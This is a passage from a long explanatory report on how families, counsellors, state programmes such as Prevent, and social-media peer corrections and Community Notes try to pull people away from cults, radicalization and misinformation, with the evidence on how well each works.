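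Most sociologists of religion rejected the clinicians' view. They pointed to Barker's results and to psychological tests that had found little sign that converts were unusually weak or disturbed. Dick Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, a law-review article from around 1980, complained that opponents of cults treated converts as if they had no motives of their own. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, asked who gains from the idea of brainwashing, since it puts all the blame on the group and none on the convert or his parents.

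The two sides also relied on different witnesses. Clinicians mostly met people who had left and wanted help, many of whom had been deprogrammed. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, says that former members who left of their own accord repeatedly gave much less hostile accounts than those whom deprogrammers had removed. Sociologists inferred that deprogrammers had taught people to see themselves as victims. Later evidence from Spain counts partly against this. Researchers questioned 101 former members of 27 groups and found that those who walked away and those who left after an outside intervention did not differ in distress or in how abusive they thought the group had been. But everyone in the sample already considered the group abusive, so the study excluded people who had left without complaints.

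Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Deprogrammers charged for their work, and the Unification Church paid for conferences that some sociologists attended. Barker was among those who defended going, though her own study had separate funding. Barker (2011) says she insisted on a full list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random.

Barker's results refute the claim that the weekends were irresistible, but few manipulators could meet that standard. A romance scammer who wins over four of every 100 people he writes to has still manipulated those four. Michael Langone, a psychologist who worked with Singer on the report, thought 4 per cent was high. He compared it with Billy Graham's evangelical rallies, where about 1 per cent of the audience came forward and then went back to their ordinary jobs. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people who agree to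 spend a weekend with a group are already more interested than a stadium crowd.

The sociologists Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent shifted the argument to what happens after people join. They treated brainwashing as a way of keeping members, chiefly by making it harder to leave. Someone who has given up her savings, job and old friends, and believes that leaving will damn her, may stay even after she begins to doubt. CREST's *Twist how beliefs may come and go*, from a British research centre on security threats, takes a similar position. It calls "brainwashing" a discredited term that can still serve as a metaphor for how core members become more committed.

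In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to accept the report by Singer and colleagues because it lacked scientific rigour, but the board added that it had too little information to take its own position in the dispute. There is much better evidence that groups can make members lose a great deal by leaving than that they can convert anyone they like. A family can help with those losses, without locking anyone up, by offering a home, some money and a way back.

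### Exit counselling, step by step

Exit counselling is a series of voluntary conversations, usually arranged by the family, that help a member reassess the group. Many of the first exit counsellors had been deprogrammers, and the two methods sometimes overlapped. A meeting might start without warning, or take place in a forest cabin that was hard to leave.

Helping someone leave a cult begins with the family, often weeks or months before any meeting with the member. *Cult Involvement* (Langone, 1985) advises parents to consider the ethics of interfering and to collect reliable information about the group before they act. A counsellor asks what the member was like beforehand, what has changed, and how the family gets on. Sometimes the counsellor learns that the member has simply chosen a religion his parents dislike. If there is good reason to worry, relatives learn the group's vocabulary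 and practise talking to the member without mocking his beliefs.

Families then restore contact if they have lost it. A mother might send her son family news and a birthday present, and ask about his week without arguing over doctrine. If he later begins to doubt the group, he will find it easier to tell someone who hasn't spent two years attacking it. Regular contact also weakens the group's claim that outsiders are hostile.

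When the family thinks the cult member may be willing, they ask him to spend a few days talking to a counsellor, who often brings a former member of the same group. The visitors show him things the group has kept from its members, such as court records about the leader, accounts that show where donations went, or early editions of a prophecy that the leaders later rewrote. They also explain how other groups recruit and hold on to people, and leave him to draw any comparison. He can check the documents himself, and a former member who describes daily life in the group accurately is hard to dismiss as someone who doesn't understand it.

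The counsellor leaves the decision to the member, who can end the conversation or go back to the group. His relatives should have agreed beforehand to stay in touch if he goes back. If he leaves the group, he may lose his home and all his friends on the same day. Parents in Langone's research described children who were ashamed, depressed and unable to make decisions for months, so the family's help has to continue after he comes home.

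A son's decision to leave a cult may not be entirely free if his parents chose and paid the counsellor and badly want him to leave. A surprise meeting with four anxious relatives puts pressure on anyone, even if they can walk out. It helps to tell him in advance who will be there and who is paying.

#### Steven Hassan

The best-known practitioner is Steven Hassan, an American who joined the Unification Church as a student in the 1970s. His family had him deprogrammed after he was injured in a road accident. He briefly took part in forced deprogrammings, then rejected them. He argued in *Combatting Cult Mind Control* (1988) that a cult builds a second identity on top of a person's original one. He later summed up cults' methods as control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion, which he calls the BITE model.

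In Hassan's approach, relatives and friends rely more on many small conversations with the member over months than on one long meeting. They try to bring out his original personality by recalling shared memories. They discuss another group's methods before mentioning the member's own group, because he will judge an unfamiliar group less defensively. They may also ask him to imagine leaving and being happy, to weaken the fear that leaving would ruin him.

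Sociologists who reject the idea of brainwashing object to the theory behind this. Many items on the BITE list, such as rules about diet, sleep and dress, apply equally to a monastery or an army, and there is no agreement on how many items are too many. Parents can also use the idea of an original identity to treat the child they remember as the real one, even though most people change in their twenties.

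Some exit counsellors object for a different reason. They worry that colleagues who depend on psychological technique influence members in ways the members can't see, which is what they accuse cults of doing. They present themselves as people with important information, and try not to steer the member's response to it. Hassan can reply that his methods serve the member's freedom, but a recruiter would say the same of his own methods. A simple check for relatives is whether they could explain to the member afterwards exactly what they did and why.

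### What the success rates show

Deprogrammers have claimed success rates of 75 to 85 per cent. Langone collected the first systematic figures, published in 1984, by printing a questionnaire in a newspaper about cults. Roughly 1,500 parents of members received the newspaper, and 94 replied. Sixty-two of their children had gone through forced deprogramming, which took 8.5 days on average. Thirty-nine of the 62 (63 per cent) left the group. The other 23 went back, though six of them later left voluntarily. An informal count of 23 deprogrammings in Montreal found that 15 people (65 per cent) had stayed out.

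In the same survey, at least 16 of the 32 children who hadn't been through forced deprogramming had left voluntarily by the time their parents replied. As a rough comparison, that is 50 per cent, against 73 per cent of the deprogrammed children, counting the six late leavers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about two-thirds of the departures after a deprogramming would have happened anyway.

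Cult members whose families paid for a deprogramming probably differed from those whose families didn't, and this could make deprogramming look more or less effective than it was. The families who paid had money and determination, which may make a child more likely to come home even without a deprogramming. But they may also have acted because their child was more deeply involved. Thomas Ungerleider and David Wellisch interviewed 50 current and former members for *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), and found that people who returned after deprogramming, people who left after it and people who left without it differed in how long they had belonged. A deprogrammer could therefore improve his success rate by choosing which clients to take.

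Only about 6 per cent of the newspaper's parent readers replied, and Langone himself thought that parents who had ended up in court were over-represented. Of the 54 who answered a question about harm, seven thought that deprogramming had done their child more harm than staying in the group would have. Most of the seven described a badly damaged relationship. One said that the group had treated her son as a hero for resisting. The children didn't fill in the questionnaire, and some would surely have judged the harm differently.

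Exit counselling has even less evidence behind it. One counsellor put his own success rate at 75 to 80 per cent, and in a small study that mixed exit counselling with deprogramming, 10 of 15 cases were counted as successes. There appear to be no randomised trials of exit counselling or of any other way for families to help.

### Trials with drinkers' families

The closest controlled trials concern people who drink heavily and refuse treatment. Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) works entirely through a relative. A therapist teaches the relative to avoid accidentally making drinking easier, as a wife does when she phones her husband's employer with excuses, and to make sober time more rewarding. The relative also learns to recognise when the drinker might accept help and to suggest treatment then.

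William Miller, Robert Meyers and Scott Tonigan (1999) randomly assigned 130 relatives to CRAFT or to one of two established alternatives.

| What relatives were taught | Drinkers who entered treatment |
|---|---|
| CRAFT | 64% |
| Johnson intervention: prepare and hold a family meeting to confront the drinker | 30% |
| Al-Anon: join a support group, look after themselves and accept that they can't control the drinking | 13% |

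According to *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*, the relatives who succeeded with CRAFT needed only four or five sessions on average. Al-Anon's low figure is expected, because it doesn't aim to get drinkers into treatment. About 70 per cent of the families assigned to confront the drinker never held the meeting. Where they did, 75 per cent of the drinkers entered treatment, which is close to the success rate deprogrammers claimed. Deprogrammers' figures likewise leave out families who considered a confrontation but couldn't face it. CRAFT did better in this trial largely because relatives were willing to carry it out.

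Results elsewhere vary widely. *‘Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support’*, a Swedish study of parents, cites treatment-entry rates from about 20 to 86 per cent. *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats* reports less encouraging results from 18 Danish treatment centres. After three months, 29 per cent of relatives who received CRAFT in person said that the drinker had entered treatment, compared with about 15 per cent of those who received only a self-help book. The numbers were small, so the gap could be due to chance, and 40 per cent of the 249 relatives couldn't be reached at follow-up. If none of the missing relatives had succeeded, the rate for in-person CRAFT would fall to roughly 17 per cent.

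Even this much may not carry over to parents of cult members. A drinker usually knows that his drinking causes trouble, whereas a convert may think that joining was the best decision of her life. CRAFT also depends on everyday contact. A wife can reward her husband for a sober evening by suggesting a film, but parents who get one phone call a month have few chances to reward anything. Parents also have to contend with the group's leaders, who can warn a member about them as soon as she mentions the call.

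The trials also measured whether drinkers entered treatment rather than whether they stopped drinking, and a convert has no obvious treatment program to enter. A comparable first step might be agreeing to spend a week at home or to meet a former member. Charities that advise these families could test whether the method makes such steps more likely by randomly choosing which families get the training first.

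## Can families and friends interrupt violent radicalization?

Radicalization is the process by which someone comes to support or use terrorist violence. A recruiter sometimes guides it over months, but people also radicalize among friends or alone with material they find online. Parents whose son has joined a religious commune can usually wait for him to have doubts. With a son who is planning an attack, strangers may die if the parents wait, and the family may be the only people who know enough to warn anybody.

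### What people close to attackers knew

Most of the evidence concerns lone-actor terrorists, who plan or carry out attacks largely by themselves. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert used public records to study 119 of them. In 79 per cent of cases, other people knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, family or friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism. In a later presentation, *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (2019), Gill reports that others knew about the person's grievances, ideology and desire to hurt people in 86.5 per cent of cases.

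RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, reports lower figures. It found "leakage" by only 46 per cent of attackers, meaning that they gave someone else an indication of their extreme views or plans, intentionally or not. Friends or family were the audience for 45 per cent of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers, but for only 18 per cent of the leakage by right-wing ones. Multiplying these shares suggests that friends or family heard something from roughly one in five religiously inspired attackers and one in 12 right-wing ones.

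Part of the gap between 64 per cent and one in five may come from how the records were made. A remark to a cousin enters a dataset only if a journalist or court wrote it down, and reporters search much harder after a deadly attack than after a failed plot. Friends may also remember a vague comment as a warning once they know what happened. It seems safe to conclude that somebody close to the attacker often knew something, but not that two-thirds of families could have stopped an attack.

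All these studies also start with attackers and look back, so they don't show how many people say equally alarming things and never hurt anyone. A worried relative needs to know that to judge the risk.

The person who hears about a plan may sympathise with it. *Scattered Attacks* notes that many lone actors have had direct personal ties to radical networks. A friend from such a network supports the cause without being part of the plot, and so has less reason to report it. Some relatives share the cause too. The two gunmen who attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris in 2015 were brothers.

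### Why the people who know keep quiet

In an interview with the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, Horgan blamed the bystander effect. People tend to do less in an emergency when others are present, partly because each expects someone else to act. This could explain why six colleagues who all heard the same rant stay silent, but it explains less about a brother who heard the plan in private, since he has no reason to think anyone else will report it.

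Michele Grossman, an Australian researcher, studied what relatives and friends would do in this position. Paul Thomas and colleagues then repeated her work in Britain, and CREST's *Barriers reporting people suspected of violent extremism* summarises what they found. They gave community members, particularly young adults, realistic stories about someone close to them becoming involved in violent extremism, and asked in long interviews what they would do. They also interviewed counter-terrorism police, Prevent staff and community workers. (Prevent is the British government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists.)

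People who considered reporting someone were mainly motivated by concern for that person. Because going to the police seemed so serious, most would first try to talk the person out of it, then consult relatives, friends or a trusted community figure, and only then report. They wanted to speak face to face with a local officer rather than a counter-terrorism specialist, to see how seriously the officer took them. Most thought a telephone hotline was suitable only in an emergency, and few would confide in a doctor. They also wanted someone to tell them what happened afterwards. However, the *Prevent Survey findings report*, an older government survey, found that over a quarter of respondents would be more likely to make a referral if they could do it online.

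These steps are sensible if the danger is months away but risky if it is close, because each conversation takes time and a failed attempt to dissuade the person may teach him to hide his plans. The interviews can't show how often that happens, because participants were describing how they would treat an imaginary friend. Many would probably find it harder to report a real one.

Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans (2016) studied the same problem through interviews, group discussions and a survey while evaluating a Muslim-led prevention programme in the US state of Maryland. Friends seemed more likely than parents or teachers to notice early signs of violent extremism, but fear of damaging the friendship made people reluctant to seek help. Friends might therefore accept advice on what to say to the person more readily than a request to inform on him.

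### Family counselling in Germany

Hayat, a counselling service in Berlin, offers that kind of advice. It belongs to an organisation that had already helped people leave neo-Nazi groups, and since 2012 it has taken cases from a national hotline run by Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees. Daniel Koehler describes its approach in *Family Counselling as Prevention and Intervention Tool Against 'Foreign Fighters'* (2013).

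Suppose a mother phones a counsellor because her 17-year-old son has converted to Islam, thrown away his music and begun to talk about emigrating. The counsellor first tries to find out whether he is radicalizing by asking when he changed, who his new friends are, what he says about violence, and whether he has applied for a passport or given away his belongings. If he has only become devout, his mother needs an explanation of his new religion more than a plan to get him out of it.

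If there is cause for concern, the counsellor works with the mother rather than the son, who may not know that she has called. As in exit counselling, the mother learns to stop arguing about doctrine and to give him reasons to keep talking to her. She might ask him to help his younger brother with homework, or invite an uncle he respects to dinner. If he has already gone to Syria, they try to keep him phoning home, because those calls may be his only contact with anyone who wants him back. The counsellor and the family review the risk as they learn more.

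Counsellors bring in the police when they learn of a planned attack or another serious danger to life. German law makes it a crime not to report certain planned offences, including murder. In less urgent cases, the family can get help without starting a police file on the son.

Hayat had advised well over a hundred families by the mid-2010s, many of them about a relative who wanted to go to Syria or was already there. Its staff have described young people who gave up their plans to travel, but those accounts don't provide a success rate. Milena Uhlmann's official evaluation of the hotline and its partners (2017) relied mainly on interviews and had no control group. As with deprogramming, families who sought help probably differed from those who didn't.

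Counting attacks wouldn't show whether the parents' calls helped either. Even if none of 100 sons became violent after their parents called, the most likely number among 100 similar sons whose parents never called is also zero. Researchers could learn more by comparing more common outcomes, such as whether the son travelled, stayed at school or still spoke to his parents a year later.

### Who refers people to Prevent

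Britain relies much more on public institutions. Since 2015 the law has required schools, universities, health services, councils, prisons and police to look out for people who might be drawn into terrorism. A relative can also refer someone. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) directs worried members of the public to the ACT Early website or a police advice line.

Specialist police officers assess each referral. If they see a real risk, they pass the case to a Channel panel. The local council chairs the panel, which usually includes teachers, social workers and health staff. The panel decides whether to adopt the case and offer support, often from a mentor. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review by the programme's interim commissioner, describes mentors taking a person with antisemitic views to the National Holocaust Centre and introducing disabled veterans to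 someone attracted to fighting in Syria. Support is voluntary, and a parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18.

The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) gives the most complete recent figures, which cover April 2024 to March 2025.

| Stage | Cases | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to Prevent | 8,778 | 100% |
| Discussion at a Channel panel | 1,727 | 20% |
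| Adoption by the panel | 1,472 | 17% |
| Recorded consent to support | 767 | 9% |

In 2024–25, schools and other educational bodies made 36 per cent of the referrals and the police made 30 per cent. Friends and family had made only 2 per cent the year before, according to Anderson. Their referrals then fell by 7 per cent while the total rose by 27 per cent, so they probably made about 1.5 per cent in 2024–25, or some 130 referrals.

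The statistics may understate what families contribute, because a mother who confides in a head teacher is counted as a school referral if the school then contacts the police. Parents also matter after the referral. The Children's Commissioner counted 4,715 referrals of children in the same year, more than half of the total, and those children could receive Channel support only if a parent or guardian agreed.

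Most of the reported rise in the share of referrals adopted as cases, from 7 to 17 per cent in a year, comes from a change in counting. The Home Office used to count a case as adopted once the person had consented, and now counts it when the panel decides. Under the old method, the latest figure would be about 9 per cent, the same as the average since 2015.

Of the 1,123 adopted Channel cases that had closed, 85 per cent ended with no further concern about radicalization, but this figure can't show how well the support works because it includes people whom Channel never supported. In total, 616 people had refused consent, while only 174 closed cases counted as withdrawals and 349 cases were still open. Even if all of those withdrawals and open cases involved refusals, at least 93 people who had refused support must be among those who left with no further concerns.

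STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports a record 10,293 referrals of 9,957 people in the year to September 2025. Panels adopted 18 per cent, according to Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter terror programme as cases surge*. More than half of the referrals involved no identified ideology. Many of these young people may have serious problems without anybody manipulating them.

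The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, but said it is inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism. As Anderson explains, a successful case is someone who doesn't become a terrorist, and nobody can know whether he would have become one without that support. A proper test would need many years of follow-up and a control group, which is ethically difficult.

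### Why nearly every alarm is false

The audit office also found that 67 people committed or attempted terrorism offences after a referral over four years, according to Head Topics' *NAO Report Reveals Prevent Scheme Failures and High Crime Rates Among Referrals*. Another 89 committed or attempted other serious crimes, such as murder. Police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026), so the 67 amount to about one per 1,000 referrals. This rate is rough because it leaves out offences outside the four years and some people were referred more than once. The terrorism offences also include possessing terrorist documents, so people who go on to kill are rarer still.

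Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 people referred will commit a terrorism offence, and that assessors can choose between two thresholds for concern. The accuracy figures in this example are invented and probably higher than assessors achieve in practice.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders flagged | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other people flagged | 999 of 9,990 | 1,998 of 9,990 |
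| Chance that a flagged person is a future offender | 0.8% | 0.4% |

With the stricter threshold, more than 99 per cent of the people flagged would never offend, and the assessors still miss two people who will. To catch one of those two, they would have to flag about 1,000 more people. Better training could improve these figures, but when offenders are this rare, most of the people flagged by any realistic assessment will not be offenders.

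The same arithmetic applies to families. A mother who decides that her son would never hurt anyone will nearly always be right, whether or not she has looked at the evidence carefully. Her neighbours have probably all worried about a teenager who turned out fine, so their experience will confirm her view. It would be hard to justify locking her son up on a 1 per cent chance that he will become violent, so she needs a response that is reasonable even if he is harmless, such as a conversation with a counsellor.

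A referral that turns out not to concern terrorism can still do some good. Of the 6,999 referrals that never reached a panel in 2024–25, police directed 4,363 towards other services, most often in education, health or local government. But the prospect of such help can also lead people to refer those who pose no terrorist risk. FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds* describes an independent commission's concern that staff use Prevent because young people with complex needs have nowhere else to go.

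### Three referrals before Southport

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, stabbed three girls to death at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and seriously wounded ten other people. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. Police rejected the case each time before it reached a Channel panel. Anderson thought they should at least have gathered more information after the first referral, because Rudakubana was already showing an interest in terrorism and signs of violence. But he had no clear ideology, and in practice assessors had often looked for one.

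A public inquiry led by Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, found in April 2026 that the attack "could and should have been prevented" if the attacker's parents and state agencies had acted (WYSU, 2026). The agencies each dealt with part of the problem, but Fulford found that no organisation had taken ownership of the risk, according to *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* (Jacques, 2026).

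By the end, his parents knew more than the agencies did. A week before the attack, his father stopped him from taking a taxi to his former school. GB News quotes the inquiry's finding that his parents were "too ready to excuse and defend" what he did, and that they failed to report the clear escalation in risk between 22 and 29 July. A call that week would have been far more useful than another referral from a teacher three years earlier. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a son with a history of violence trying to reach his old school was much stronger evidence than most worried parents have.

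In the earlier case of Ali Harbi Ali, the intervention failed at a later stage. His school referred him in 2014 and Channel adopted him. He hid his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and the further meetings commissioned by the police never took place. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. Anderson doubts that better handling would necessarily have prevented a murder so many years later. Still, one conversation with a stranger gave the authorities little chance of discovering his beliefs, and relatives who saw him every week would have been harder to fool.

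### Are relatives being turned into informants?

Critics have long argued that Prevent treats Muslims as suspects and discourages them from speaking freely to teachers and doctors. In 2017 a United Nations special rapporteur said the programme was stigmatising and alienating parts of the population, and so having "the opposite of its intended effect". If that is right, Prevent could lose the information it most needs, because parents who distrust it won't report concerns about their children.

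The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. Referrals rose steeply after Southport, and in 2024–25 those from health services and councils rose by about half. Yet referrals from the wider community fell by 25 per cent, and those from friends and family also fell. Distrust could explain this, but so could more relatives going to schools, which then made the referral. The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* says the Home Office has significant gaps in its understanding of what stops people from making referrals. Prevent's focus has also changed since the early criticism. In 2024–25 it received about twice as many referrals about right-wing extremism as about Islamist extremism, although a Muslim family can't tell from this how the police would treat their son.

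Supporters of family counselling reply that relatives can seek help earlier if the first person they speak to isn't a police officer. Hayat works on this principle, and the British interviews partly support it, because people wanted to consult someone they trusted before reporting. But the same people were willing to talk to a neighbourhood officer in person, and were reluctant only about the counter-terrorism specialist and the hotline. A non-police service would therefore probably help some families, and a familiar local officer might help others. Neither fully removes the conflict, since even an independent counsellor has to call the police about a planned murder.

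Families also need an accurate account of what will happen if they call. The government's *Get help for radicalisation concerns* (2024) tells them that anything they share will always be in confidence. But Rights & Security International's *Home Office and police mislead friends and family* quotes a police policy under which officers run "adequate checks" on the close family and housemates of the person referred. Police have a reason to run these checks, because relatives sometimes radicalize each other and someone in the house may be in danger. Anderson says a referral doesn't appear on ordinary employment checks, but police keep the data for at least six years and can share it with MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, when national security requires it. An adviser could explain all this at the start of the call. Some callers would hang up, but those who stayed would be less likely to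 feel betrayed if an officer later asked about their other children.

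## Do corrections from peers work on social networks?

On a social network, anyone who sees a false claim can reply with a correction at once. The correction may change what the poster believes, what other readers believe, or how many people share the claim. Researchers have measured these effects separately, and a correction can succeed at one and fail at another.

### What onlookers learn

Observational correction is the change in onlookers' beliefs when they see someone else's false claim corrected. Vraga (2017), in *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media*, describes an experiment she and Leticia Bode ran with students. They made a mock Twitter feed in which a stranger shared a news story blaming the Zika outbreak on genetically modified mosquitoes. Some students saw a correction from another user, some from the US Centers for Disease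 Control and Prevention (CDC), and some from both. A control group saw a feed that didn't mention Zika. The experiment had 1,384 participants, according to Institute for PR's *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media*.

In one experiment, a single correction from an anonymous user didn't reduce belief in a false story, but a correction from the CDC did. The CDC's correction worked even better when it backed up a user who had already replied. In another experiment, Vraga found that a peer's correction worked only if it cited a source.

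Who posts a correction matters less when its content is authoritative. Vraga and Bode (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, showed 1,596 people a mock Facebook feed. In some versions, a user recommended hot baths to prevent COVID-19, and either the World Health Organization (WHO) or an ordinary user replied with a WHO graphic. The graphic explained that a hot bath does not raise body temperature or prevent infection. In other versions, the graphic appeared without the false claim.

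On a five-point scale, people who saw the graphic believed the claim about body temperature 0.26 to 0.46 points less than the control group did. Who posted it made no significant difference. A week later, the effect was still detectable in three of the four versions. But the user had actually claimed that baths prevent COVID-19, and belief in that didn't fall straight away. More than half of the control group already thought it was false, so belief had little room to fall. The two beliefs were also almost unrelated in the control group, so disproving one gave people little reason to drop the other. Similarly, a relative who disproves one detail of a fiancé's story may not weaken belief in the rest.

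Ordinary replies have less effect. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed real Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. A short reply calling a post false reduced belief in it, or willingness to share it, by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Only two of the 12 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, both in India and both for replies that linked to a fact check. Across the three countries, adding a link made no significant difference. The effects were smallest in the United Kingdom, possibly because few participants there believed the posts to begin with.

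Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, give different estimates of the average effect of corrections. One combined 24 tests of correcting health misinformation on social media, with 6,086 participants, and estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who saw a correction would hold a more accurate belief than about 66 per cent of those who didn't.

A larger meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín covered 75 studies of science misinformation, on social media and elsewhere, and found an average effect of only 0.11 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute this result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), and Chan and Albarracín defend it in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Neither side's figures separate out the effect of replies by ordinary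 users, for which the three-country experiment is a better guide.

Wrong corrections also persuade people. In three experiments in the UK, Germany and Italy, *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* found that replies calling true news false made people believe it less. If someone correctly warns that an investment is a scam, the manipulator could have accomplices reply that it paid them in full.

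### The person who gets corrected

People who post false claims mostly ignore corrections. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Twitter in which 73 per cent of corrections got no response.

Corrections seem to work better between friends than between strangers. Drew Margolin, Aniko Hannak and Ingmar Weber (2018) studied Twitter replies that linked to fact checks. According to a summary in 1Cademy's *Political fact-checking on Twitter* (2021), they found 229 corrections that had received an answer. The answer accepted the correction 73 per cent of the time when the two people followed each other and 39 per cent of the time when they were strangers. People were also more likely to answer a mutual contact (44 per cent) than a stranger (24 per cent). Multiplying these rates suggests that about 32 in every 100 corrections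 between mutual contacts led to visible acceptance, compared with 9 in 100 between strangers.

A second set of tweets showed the same pattern. According to 1Cademy's summary, Margolin and colleagues attribute it to people feeling accountable to those they know. But friends may choose better times to correct someone or correct milder errors, and a person may concede in public to avoid conflict without changing their mind.

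To test the effect of a very weak social tie, Martel and colleagues used automated accounts that looked like ordinary American men to correct people who had shared false political stories. A day earlier, the accounts had followed some of these people, chosen at random, and liked three of their tweets. Among people who supported the same party as the account, this raised the share who responded by 6.6 percentage points. Replies rejecting the correction accounted for most of the increase, rising by 5.2 points. Positive responses rose by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. A day-old connection can evidently prompt a reply, but it doesn't create the trust that people may have in an old friend.

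*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence of harm. Automated accounts sent polite replies to users who had shared one of 11 false stories, with a link to the fact-checking site Snopes. MIT News reports in *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* that over the next 24 hours, the news sources these users retweeted became about 1 per cent less accurate, the political content over 1 per cent more partisan, and the language about 3 per cent more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves didn't get worse.

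These effects are small, and the experiment measured what people shared next rather than whether they still believed the original story. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a public correction distracts people from accuracy, perhaps because they are embarrassed. That would fit the role shame plays when people reject warnings about fraud. A relative can avoid the audience by speaking privately, but the experiment didn't test private corrections because its automated accounts couldn't send private messages.

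The two experiments aren't independent evidence. Both started with 2,000 users, 11 stories that Snopes had debunked and accounts with at least 1,000 followers, so they probably report on the same corrections.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes builds peer correction into X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes with sources under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Readers see a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

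A note liked by 60 people on the left and nobody on the right will normally stay hidden, while one liked by 15 people on each side has a much better chance of appearing. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without using any questions about politics, and Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting scale closely matches left and right. The software then calculates how much of a note's support the raters' viewpoints would predict, and bases the note's score on the rest. It also holds scores close to zero until enough ratings arrive, and in practice a note needs about ten to appear.

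### How much notes slow a false claim

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. All had at least one proposed note, but only 16.9 per cent displayed one. For every post with a visible note, they built a comparison from posts that had been spreading in a similar way but never displayed one.

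Once a note appeared, further reposts fell by 46.1 per cent. Over the whole life of the post, reposts fell by only 11.6 per cent, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note arrived. Notes that appeared sooner reduced reposts by more.

| Time from post to visible note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
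| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. The 46 per cent figure is better supported, because other researchers used a different method and found similar declines in the same months. X's randomized test also found that notes made people 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Views fell by only 13.5 per cent after a note appeared, so many people still saw the claim, but with a correction attached.

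*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out a contradiction in one research group's findings. The group estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent, then found in a later analysis that they had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes could work well on the posts that display them and still make little difference overall if most come late or never appear.

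Corrections to health claims have been slow. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) analysed about 30,000 health-related notes and found a median delay of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote the first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Readers never saw 87.9 per cent of the notes because they didn't get enough votes for a verdict.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86 per cent. Other changes at X may have contributed to the rise.

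In June 2026 their own AI writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, its note came first 60 per cent of the time. Only about one in ten of the posts for which it submitted a note displayed one of its notes. On 30 per cent of the posts with a visible note, only people had proposed notes.

Li and Bakker, at MIT, ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum found the AI notes more helpful on average, by about 10 percentage points among centrists and by less on the right. But X showed readers only 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.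 When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many would have been shown wasn't significant.

A note rated helpful isn't necessarily true. Miller and colleagues cite a check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate, but the check predates the AI writers.

### What carries over to a private relationship

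Community Notes depends on bystanders to see a claim, ask for a note or write one, and rate the note. Its AI writers choose from posts that users have questioned, so they depend on bystanders too. Nobody else was reading when "Brandon" told Jackie Crenshaw that he had added $60,000 to her account, so no volunteer could have attached a note to the message.

Peer correction could still help at the start, when a scammer advertises an investment or a movement looks for recruits in public. A reader who sees a sourced warning under the advertisement may never send the first message. Speed matters here too, because a warning posted the next morning comes too late for anyone who has already moved to a private app.

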